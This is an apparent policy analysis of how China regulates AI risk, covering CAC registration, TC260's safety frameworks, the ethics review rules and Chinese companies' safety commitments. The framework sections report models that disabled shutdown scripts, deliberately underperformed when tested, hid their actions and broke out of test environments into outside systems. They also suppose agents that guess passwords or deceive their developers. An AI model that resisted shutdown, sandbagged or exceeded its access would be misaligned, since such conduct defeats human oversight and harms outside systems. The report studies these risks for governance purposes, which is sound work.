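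The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. A year later the total was 748, and provincial offices had registered another 435 apps and functions built on models already filed, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 446 new filings in 2025 come to more than eight a week. Officials could hardly give each one a long specialist examination, but few of these services run on a model near the frontier, so officials could reserve the demanding tests for the strongest models.

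TC260 could write such tests quickly. It published its technical document less than seven months after the Measures took effect, and companies already have to update their question banks every month. Ng's proposed test for help with biological weapons is therefore practical. The CAC can already stop a launch, a power that an American regulator would need to gain before it could require the same test. This is the best argument for taking the Chinese system seriously as a check on misuse.

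But useful tests for catastrophic risk would need different methods and different people. A content reviewer can easily recognise a slogan about Taiwan independence, but it takes a virologist to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. It is more important to find out whether the advice lets a beginner do something they could not do before. A test of hacking ability needs a simulated network for the model to attack. The regulators would also have to set a separate pass mark for each of these risks, because otherwise a model could fail the weapons questions and still pass on its average score.

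Officials would also have to enforce the new tests against companies in a hurry. The 2025 standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology question how far officials can enforce even its stricter current provisions, given the industry's "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration". The CAC has given way to companies before. Its draft rules on AI companions required a human to take over the conversation in a crisis, such as a user talking of suicide. The final version, in force since July 2026, requires only "necessary intervention measures", although the CAC strengthened its protections for children, as AI Safety in China explains.

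### Enforcement and the other binding rules

Officials do act against AI products already on the market. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The regulator can clearly act on a large scale, but these figures show that it is used to handling problems where there is a post or a product to take down. If a model is able to plan a cyberattack, there is nothing to delete until somebody uses that ability.

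The AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, requires the state to support AI research, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. It appears in a chapter on how the state will support and promote cybersecurity. AI Safety in China points out that the clause does not directly address specific dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Regulators could still cite its wording if they later write stricter rules.

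In September 2025, TC260 also published guidelines on how companies should respond to AI emergencies. They sort incidents into four levels of severity and call for response teams, drills and reports to regulators. They go slightly further than the registration test, since one example of a content incident is an AI system that shares hacking techniques. They do not deal with loss of control, but a company that followed them would at least have a response team and a way to reach regulators if one of its agents began to behave strangely.

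The ethics review measures of April 2026 matter more here because they cover work that registration leaves out. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions now require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they go ahead. An earlier draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the ministry removed those words. A developer that trains a frontier model only for internal use should therefore still have to submit the project for review.

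Some high-risk projects need a further review by experts. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the high-risk list includes technologies that can make highly autonomous decisions and those that can mobilise public opinion. An AI agent that runs a laboratory's experiments or servers might well count as highly autonomous. If reviewers interpret that category broadly, China would have a binding check on some of the systems most likely to escape control, before the registration test.

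The company usually reviews itself, which is a weakness. It can hire an outside service centre instead, but the same centre is not allowed to do both the ordinary and the expert review of one project. The measures leave much of the detail on risk assessment and reviewers' skills to later standards. CAICT, the state think tank that tests AI models, has announced plans to work on these standards with another standards institute. Until the standards are ready, a committee of a developer's own employees could approve a dangerous training run after asking mainly about privacy and bias.

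Courts act after harm has occurred. The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI liability in 2026, and the prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful about ordinary injuries. But liability is a poor deterrent to catastrophe, because no developer could pay the damages from a pandemic, and the victims might never be able to trace one to a particular model.

### The comprehensive law that has not arrived

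A national AI law could fill some of these gaps, and the government has been promising one for years. The State Council's 2024 work plan described an AI law as "under preparation". In July 2024, an official of the legislature indicated that lawmakers would proceed gradually and make flexible use of existing rules. On 3 November 2026, the state planning agency said at a briefing that work on comprehensive AI legislation would speed up. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no unified national law on AI. The legislature's standing committee was meeting that week, and its agenda, printed in Yicai's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议于11月2日至6日在北京举行* (2026), included bills on Antarctica, water, finance and cross-border corruption but no AI law.

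Three groups of legal scholars have published their own draft AI laws. The most recent came from Nanjing University in April 2026, and AI Safety in China describes it as a 13-page statement of principles that would leave the details to later regulations. It would prohibit uses of AI that harm national security or serve terrorism, and it would treat certain systems as high-risk if their capabilities, such as automated decision-making or spread across borders, might cause systemic harm. Unlike the Interim Measures, it sets out separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users. Such a law could cover a company that trains a dangerous system but never opens it to the public, if the later regulations specified what the developer had to test.

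The scholars' proposals have influential opponents. Two articles in state media that month argued against a unified law, one saying that "conditions are not ripe". They mainly objected that a systematic statute would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. That is a reasonable argument for keeping test methods out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date, but it is less persuasive against a short law that gives a regulator authority over frontier models before release and lets it revise the tests as the models improve.

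Cities and provinces are also writing their own AI rules. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine 瞭望, presents this local legislation as preparation for more forward-looking national rules on AI safety. That is plausible, because Chinese governments often try out policies locally first. But the drafts that Hangzhou and Xiamen released for public comment in July 2026 were both titled as regulations to promote the AI industry.

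## How official guidance treats catastrophic risk

While China's lawmakers have held back, TC260 has published a new AI Safety Governance Framework every September, during the national cybersecurity week. The committee works under the CAC's guidance, so the three editions are a fairly good record of the dangers that concern the regulator. None carries penalties, so how strongly they show that the state takes catastrophe seriously depends on the rules officials have written to follow them up.

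### From a distant scenario to a present fault

The first edition of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) sorts risks into two groups. Geopolitechs explains that inherent risks, such as bias in the training data, come from the technology itself. Application risks come from its use, for example when an attacker gets knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons from a model.

The guidance puts loss of control in the second group, among the ethical risks. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), it says that a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power cannot be ruled out. Such a system might compete with humans for control.

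Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, organised the drafting. The new text added a third group, derivative risks, for AI's indirect effects on society, such as lost jobs. It described an AI making a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then starting to gather resources and seek power. It also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in governance logic, China Daily reported. In a commentary on the CAC's website, he wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

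Version 2.0 was also more practical. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model if a new one causes problems. The technical measures also include kill switches.

TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026. The CAC's data and technology support centre helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve AI systems and so speed up their own progress. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed or direction of AI development will go beyond what humans can predict and control.

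Citing industry reports, TC260 describes existing models that changed or disabled a shutdown script so they could finish a task. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. This last example may refer to July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety test results harder to trust.

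TC260 lists these cases under inherent risks, a few lines below hallucinations. It still lists escape from human control among the derivative risks, but it now also treats disobedience as a fault in current products. This matters more than the dramatic language of the earlier editions because engineers can test for disobedience. It is fairly easy to give a model a task, announce a shutdown and see whether the model tampers with the shutdown script, whereas no engineer can test whether an AI will one day compete with humanity for control.

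Version 3.0 similarly covers both the familiar danger of cyberattackers who give a model orders in ordinary language and the danger that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to break into another system. For instance, an agent that must recover a lost file might find that the only copy is on another company's server and start guessing passwords. TC260 says that in severe cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

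The framework is weaker on what to do about catastrophe. Its opening principles make promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority". The same paragraph calls for active research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks, but that research is a job for officials and scholars, so the call requires nothing of developers. TC260 also asks for timely measures against risks to "human survival and development", but it lists these alongside risks to the public's rights and to national security.

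Other entries in the document serve purposes besides model safety. For example, TC260 lists foreign countries' use of export controls to cut off chips and software among the safety risks in computing infrastructure. Such cutoffs are a real problem for Chinese developers and a useful complaint for Chinese diplomats, but they have nothing to do with whether a model is safe.

### Grades, agents and open models

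Version 2.0 contained a preliminary discussion of how to grade risks, and version 3.0 gives grading more weight. Under the principles in Appendix 1, a grade depends on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, and developers should match their precautions to the grade. An agent that helps to run a city's power supply should therefore face stricter controls than an app that suggests recipes, even if both use the same model.

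This approach works well for products. It is less suited to a frontier model used internally, where a few hundred of the developer's engineers might use it to write code. The setting seems ordinary and there are few users, so only the intelligence criterion would mark the system as dangerous. A good grading scheme would let that criterion outweigh the other two.

Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, described three layers of assessment in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies should assess themselves, outside bodies should verify the results, and regulators should carry out reviews and spot checks. But in the same report Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's support centre, said there were still no routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components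 or the strength of safety guardrails. These are easier to test than whether a model is hiding its abilities.

Agents get the longest appendix, a nine-page framework for managing their risks. The main text describes four weaknesses that developers need to manage. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers:

- Someone could steal the agent's login details, or the company could give it access to accounts it doesn't need.
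- The agent could misunderstand its instructions, or an outsider could redirect it to a different goal.
- A tool that it relies on, such as a currency converter, could feed it false data.
- An attacker could plant a false bank account number in its memory, which it would then use for months.

All four are serious. Precautions against them would also help with loss of control, since an agent with narrow permissions can do less damage whatever causes it to misbehave. But the four risks mainly involve accidents and outside attackers. An agent that deceives its own developer is a different problem, because the developer may be relying on the agent's logs and test results to find the fault.

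TC260 accepts the main criticism of open models, that users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy. But it also criticizes closed models because their rules are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust. The comparison is fair, though limited, and it suggests that TC260 doesn't regard open release as the more dangerous choice.

Version 3.0 also sets out forbidden conduct in downloading and using open models, according to the presenter of a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). As he described them, these red lines apply to a model's users. They would do little to stop a criminal abroad who has already downloaded the weights.

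### Turning the frameworks into standards

On 8 May 2026, four months before version 3.0, the CAC, the state planning agency and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the government's most specific guidance on agents, a joint document called "Implementation Opinions". Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* regards this as the first time China has treated agents as future digital infrastructure that needs its own governance. Under the Opinions, developers should get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' autonomous decisions. The document also lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities.

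These requests are sensible, and a company could act on them immediately, but they don't specify how quickly a developer must be able to stop an agent or how it should prove that it can. Eleven days later, TC260 published ethics guidelines for AI applications, which SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) describes as a principle-based reference.

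TC260's 90-page report on agent safety, which proposed eight new standards, has more technical detail. It identifies 11 threats and matches them with countermeasures. AI Safety in China notes that the report deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, although it does include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

Until March 2026, the committee's work on AI safety belonged mainly to a group on emerging technologies that also handled quantum computing. The committee now has an AI Safety Working Group, which brings together people who study frontier risks and people who test systems for the state. Its chair is from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs are from CAICT, CNCERT, a police research institute and a national centre for evaluating information security.

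On 4 April TC260 announced its priorities for the year: classifying and grading the security of AI applications, assessing the maturity of companies' AI security, human-like companion services, agents, guardrails, and the protection of data and personal information. AI Safety in China describes the new group as a sign that AI safety has become more important to the committee. That seems right, but the priorities do not include weapons, self-replication or deception of testers. Standards on agents and guardrails could address some of these risks if the drafters chose to include them.

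TC260's plan for future standards will be a better indication. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework came out, the committee published a blueprint of the standards it would write to put that version into practice. By April 2026 it had not published one for version 2.0, which introduced the principle of preventing loss of control.

The guideline on AI emergencies gives another reason for doubt. TC260 published it only a week after version 2.0, but it does not explicitly address frontier risks, as AI Safety in China points out. The two documents may simply have had different drafters and timetables.

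### What leaders and ministries emphasise

Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 gave the subject political weight. Besides the line on forestalling loss of control, he asked the authorities to watch AI's "intrinsic and derivative risks", which are two of TC260's three categories. He also said AI should "always remain under human control", and version 3.0 uses nearly the same words in its principle on preventing loss of control. Because the technical documents and Xi's speeches now share a vocabulary, an official who proposes a rule on runaway agents can present it as carrying out Xi's instructions.

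On his visit to Washington in September, Xi again said that AI must stay under human control, according to SCSP, and the two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents involving superintelligence. He was still calling for cooperation on AI safety in November, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but none of these statements commits Chinese companies to anything.

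State Security Minister Chen Yixin presented the danger differently in his essay of 13 September, one day before version 3.0 came out. He started with political security, then turned to dangerous capabilities and warned that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. A minister who sees the threat this way will want stronger Chinese defences, and perhaps equally capable Chinese models to help with them, but he has less reason to ask Chinese developers for restraint.

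Officials have said less about weapons. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the central government wrote that risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses were becoming "increasingly prominent". The paper was apparently the first central government policy document to make that point explicitly. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention dangers from AI. AI Safety in China suggests that the government may have singled out chemicals only to highlight a workshop on them that China had recently co-hosted, since other government bodies have discussed the biological and nuclear risks.

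The same month, CAICT published the report that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. CAICT proposed ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are fairly mild but happen often. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence ranks lower because it seems unlikely in the near term and the technology is immature, even though CAICT rates the possible harm as very high. The report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

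CAICT's reasoning is a poor way to plan for catastrophe, though it is normal for a ministry that has to divide a budget, and the report does recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation. A regulator can improve the rules after each data leak, but may not get a second chance with a system that has escaped control. If officials wait for the technology to mature before they make this risk a higher priority, they will start preparing when they have the least time left.

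The ranking also looks out of date. Ten months later, TC260 described models that had disabled shutdown scripts and broken into outside systems. Although these models were not artificial general intelligence, their behavior makes the low estimate of likelihood harder to defend, and by CAICT's own method the priority should rise. In February 2026, CAICT itself added loss of control to the plan for its voluntary model tests.

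### Which warnings have become duties

Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, confirms in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory. It also can't create penalties, because China's Administrative Penalty Law lets authorities create them only through laws, regulations and formal government rules. A TC260 framework is none of these, and neither is a set of policy opinions such as the May document on agents. A developer can therefore be penalized for ignoring these warnings only where a binding rule covers the same issue.

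| Danger described in the frameworks | Nearest binding duty | What is still only guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Pass the registration test before opening a service to the public | Very little |
| Contaminated data and backdoors | Check training data and inspect models as part of registration | Routine testing by outsiders |
| Highly autonomous systems | Hold an ethics review, with outside experts for some projects | What reviewers must test and when they must refuse |
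| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | None that names these dangers | Specific tests and precautions |
| Agents that exceed their permissions | None specific to agents | Monitoring, intervention and human approval |
| Models that resist shutdown or deceive testers | None | All of it |
| Recursive self-improvement | None | A call for vigilance |
| Open models without their safeguards | None specific to releasing weights | Limits on how people download and use them |

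The duties become weaker as the possible harm grows. A company that launches a chatbot without registering it breaks a clear rule. If that company discovers that its newest model disables shutdown scripts, no Chinese rule specifically requires it to tell anyone, fix the fault or stop using the model internally. The ethics review comes closest to filling this gap, but a committee might comply without asking whether engineers can shut the system down.

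Guidance can still matter without penalties of its own. Wen calls version 3.0 a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company. If an agent wiped a hospital's records, for example, the CAC could call in the developer and ask why it had not limited the agent's permissions as TC260 advised. The CAC also decides whether the developer's next chatbot may open to the public, and its officials have wide discretion, so companies have good reason to read the guidance closely.

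Courts could use the frameworks in a similar way. Under the Supreme People's Court's opinion on AI, a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault, according to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous. A judge has to decide what a careful developer would have done, and may well consult a detailed government framework to do so. That gives companies a reason to follow the advice on agents now. This incentive is strongest for ordinary accidents with a victim who can sue.

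Regulators' powers to stop a project are similarly limited. The generative AI rules let them suspend a public service. Zhou Hui, the legal scholar who led work on one of the draft AI laws, wants a "safety valve" that would explicitly authorize the State Council to halt the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He also says that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law yet.

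Officials could reasonably reply that the technology is changing too fast for fixed rules, and that guidance lets them learn before they legislate. Two years is not long in lawmaking, but the government has moved faster on risks it considered urgent. Companion chatbots were on TC260's list of priorities in April 2026, and binding rules on them were in force by July. TC260 first wrote about self-replicating, power-seeking AI in September 2024, but developers still have no specific legal duty to test for it.

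The planned standard on classifying and grading AI applications may be the quickest way to change that. The CAC could require companies to grade their models at registration and to test any model above a certain level of intelligence for deception and resistance to shutdown. These tests would still not cover models that companies use only internally.

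## What Chinese companies promised and what they have done

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of the AIIA, the industry alliance that CAICT leads. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) described the commitments as the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. They are voluntary, so their value depends on how much the companies promised and whether they carry it out.

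### The December 2024 commitments

Six of China's seven main developers signed: DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance (through its cloud company, Volcano Engine). The other 11 signatories were Baidu, Huawei, Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, 01.AI, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot AI, the seventh main developer, was not on this first list. Its absence matters more now that its open models are among the largest in the world.

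The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) have six parts. In Commitment I, which covers organisation, each company promises to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and a specialised team to assess risks. Each also promises to set "realistic safety risk baselines", manage risks throughout development and deployment, and adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source work. The company itself decides what counts as realistic or appropriate.

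Under Commitment II, a company's experts attack a model before it is released or updated to find out how it can go wrong, a practice called red-teaming. For large models, the companies give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These tests matter to a hospital, because a model that misreads a drug dose could kill a patient, but they wouldn't necessarily show whether the same model could help a criminal break into the hospital's network.

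In Commitments III and IV, on data and infrastructure, the companies promise to look for poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and control who can see it. They also promise to monitor their hardware and software, run regular mock attacks on their own systems and prepare emergency procedures. Much of this is ordinary cybersecurity, but it could reduce catastrophic risk somewhat. Unreleased models would be harder to steal from a well-defended company, and staff who have practised for emergencies could react faster to a misbehaving agent.

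Under Commitment V, companies promise to disclose their safety measures, describe what each model can do, where it applies and what its limits are, and tell the public about potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. Under Commitment VI, they promise to research frontier safety, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and to share the findings. The phrase "uncontrollable elements" is the closest the document comes to mentioning loss of control, and companies promise only to study the problem.

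Suppose a signatory's red team found before launch that a new model could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. The company would have kept its promise to test, and it would still have to give the public some information about potential risks and follow its own mitigation process. But if that process allowed the launch with a warning in the service agreement, the company could release the model without breaking any of the six commitments.

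### How the Seoul commitments differ

In May 2024, 16 AI companies had already signed a stricter document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments organised. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found similar and sometimes identical language in the Seoul and Chinese commitments, and thought the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

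| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A responsible leader and a specialised safety team | Internal governance with clear roles and enough resources |
| Testing | Red-teaming before each release or update | Risk assessment before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training |
| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines that each company sets | Thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable |
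| Response to a dangerous result | A general process for reducing risks | Explicit steps for a model that reaches a threshold |
| Duty to stop | None | No development or deployment if the company can't keep risks below the thresholds |
| Publication | Safety measures, capabilities, limits and potential risks | A safety framework that sets out the thresholds and steps |
| Open models | Appropriate safety measures | No separate clause |
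| Data and infrastructure | Two detailed commitments | Security for unreleased model weights |
| Research | Frontier safety, including agents and robots | Risks to society from frontier AI |

The Chinese text lacks the parts of the Seoul commitments that could stop a launch. MLex (2025) quotes the strongest of them, a promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot bring the risks below its thresholds. The AIIA's baselines differ from these thresholds because a company doesn't have to publish them or tie any decision to them. For example, a baseline could require a model to refuse 95 per cent of harmful requests, while a Seoul threshold would be closer to a rule against releasing a model that gives a beginner substantial help with a pathogen.

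The Chinese commitments also don't name any catastrophic harm. Singer counts red-teaming as common ground between the documents, which is fair if we compare only the method. But a company could direct all its red-teaming at medical errors and bad legal advice and still satisfy Commitment II.

Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after its crackdown on technology companies during the Covid years. He also sees reason to take the Chinese text more seriously than its wording implies, because AIIA working groups helped write an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and their recommendations became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If officials follow the same route again, companies may be drafting their future legal duties, and the thresholds missing from the text could be missing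 from the law too.

The Chinese text is ahead in having a clause on open-source releases, where Chinese companies are especially strong and a mistake is hardest to undo. The clause would be more useful if it specified what a company must check before publishing weights.

### What followed the signing

CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. According to Concordia AI, it also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as examples. Both policies link dangerous capabilities to required precautions, so CAICT knew about this approach even though the commitments do not include it.

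In July 2025, seven months after signing, DeepSeek and other large signatories disclosed what they had done to implement the commitments. Such self-reports can show that a company has a safety team and a testing routine. They are less useful for judging whether the tests are any good, unless outsiders can repeat the tests or inspect the results.

MLex reported on 7 February 2025 that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed the Seoul commitments, bringing the Chinese total to three. Signatories were supposed to share their safety frameworks before a summit in Paris that began three days later, so the newcomers had almost no time to write one. AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, although the newcomers had by then had eight months and Zhipu nearly a year and a half. It also found that compliance elsewhere was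 patchy.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) suggests that compliance has been patchy. The institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed five Western signatories in November 2025. All five had published a safety framework. Two had substantially implemented theirs, according to their own survey answers, and one was still doing so. The institute couldn't tell whether the other two had. The Chinese signatories had not yet published frameworks, so outsiders had no written policy to judge them against.

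At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CAICT and other members of the China AI Safety and Development Association presented a revised version of the AIIA commitments. They added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and rewrote the sixth, which now commits companies to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent such abuse in high-risk situations. This comes closer to addressing catastrophic misuse, though the text still does not say which fields or situations it means. But the new Commitment VI no longer mentions "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the commitments' only clear reference to loss of control.

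The revision also led to an argument about DeepSeek. AI Frontiers described a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". One critic replied that there had been no second round to sign. The critic said the July document was the AIIA's plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was implementing the first version.

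The document only partly supports the critic. It is a series of promises about what "we" will do, which is unusual for a work plan. CAICT also said it would work with signatory companies to implement the text through disclosure, testing and verification. But the promises come from the association's members, which are mainly universities, laboratories and think tanks, and no list of companies follows them. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it refused anything.

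AI Safety in China notes that thirteen Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments on the safety of AI agents in early February 2026, again under the AIIA's leadership. The AIIA has since collected good practices from cloud providers and run security tests on them in response to the spread of the OpenClaw agent program. Cloud providers are a sensible place to intervene because many people run agents on rented servers, and a provider can change the default settings for all its customers.

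### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the most systematic outside assessment of the companies. It covers nine companies, three of them Chinese. The institute collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven independent experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their scores. The panel included Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

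| Area | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | D- | D- | F | F | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- | D | D- |

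Nationality alone does not explain the overall grades. Z.ai and Alibaba finished above the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, which came last. Anthropic earned the highest grade, which was only a C+. Z.ai and DeepSeek both fell from a D in the previous edition, while their models were becoming more capable.

Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, an area that covers performance on safety benchmarks, watermarks and users' privacy. Both got a C-, above Meta's D-. But all three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and outside testing before release. This is roughly what one would expect if companies focused on what Chinese regulators check.

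The institute similarly attributes the three companies' ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment rather than to "independent safety leadership". None of them had published a safety framework. The reviewers were harshest about the companies' plans for highly advanced AI, which amounted to following government guidance, an approach the index calls "complete passivity".

That criticism has force largely because the state's guidance is undemanding. The guidance has no specific tests for deception or resistance to shutdown, so a company that waits for instructions has none to carry out. Deferring to the government is usually prudent in a one-party state, but Chinese law doesn't prevent a company from acting sooner. Z.ai had already promised in Seoul to publish thresholds, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a risk framework in Chinese terms that any developer could adapt.

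Some of the indicators do favour Western companies. Under information sharing, for example, the institute counts reports to a G7 process, participation in the European Union's code of practice and support for a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A Chinese company might test its models carefully but avoid all three for political reasons. However, the Chinese companies scored relatively well on information sharing, so these indicators can't explain their poor overall results.

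None of the three companies seems to have published a full safety framework since June. Concordia AI's headlines from July to the end of October mention a new safety department at ByteDance, the staged release of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's curbs on Kimi's cyber abilities, but no company framework. DeepSeek came closest in December with its policy on the conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models, though a full framework would also cover training and internal use. The policy is still a significant change for a company that had just received an F for safety frameworks.

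### How firm the Western pledges are

Defenders of the Chinese companies can point out that Western promises have become weaker. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a red line. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". The companies' published frameworks also tend to lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. For example, OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

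xAI shows how little a framework can be worth. It has published one, but has no procedure that connects a breached threshold with a decision about deployment, and the institute regards its thresholds as effectively non-binding. If Z.ai published a document like that tomorrow, its models would be no safer.

This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks Western companies have solved the problem, but it is less reassuring about China. Outsiders can see when a company changes a published threshold, which is how the reviewers could criticise Anthropic's retreat. A Chinese developer with an unpublished baseline could lower it just before a launch without outsiders noticing.

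The Western retreat also makes Chinese behaviour more important to everyone else, because some companies now say that whether they pause will depend on their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, on the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. A regime without China could not meet that condition, so its members could not rely on these promises and would have to compel their own companies to stop.

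### Work that companies do not publish

An assessment based on documents can miss unpublished work, such as DeepSeek's reported internal tests for frontier risks. The SemiAnalysis survey has the same limitation. Only 31 of the 857 releases it covered, or 3.6 per cent, had a published safety result for that specific model, as China Economic Review reported, and only nine had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813, though they accepted that companies could have tested in private.

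That figure may overstate the problem. The survey starts more than three years before the AIIA commitments and counts every release equally, whether it is a small speech model or a new flagship. The share of flagship models with published results would be a better guide to catastrophic risk. Failing to publish test results also does not clearly break a promise. Under Commitment V, companies promise to disclose their safety measures and each model's limitations, which they can do without publishing test scores.

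There is some evidence that companies have done internal safety work, mostly under pressure from regulators. In July 2026, the CAC praised steps by several signatories in a notice on its campaign against AI abuses (reproduced in Merits & Tree, 2026). According to the CAC, DeepSeek had added software to detect anomalies during the collection and early processing of its data. This fits DeepSeek's promise to look for poisoned data. The CAC also reported that MiniMax was identifying and blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software, that Zhipu had built a model to review images and other media as well as text, and that Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking.

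MiniMax's measure is the most relevant to catastrophic misuse, since a serious cyberattack may begin with the same kind of request, but it works only on MiniMax's own service. The other measures mainly protect data quality or filter content.

Some companies have also told the public more than their low grades suggest. Alibaba published a report in 2025 on its alignment methods, red-teaming and content screening, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The Future of Life Institute found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, and the institute credited it with some measures against threats from models used internally. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s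 Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed this was a first for a Chinese laboratory.

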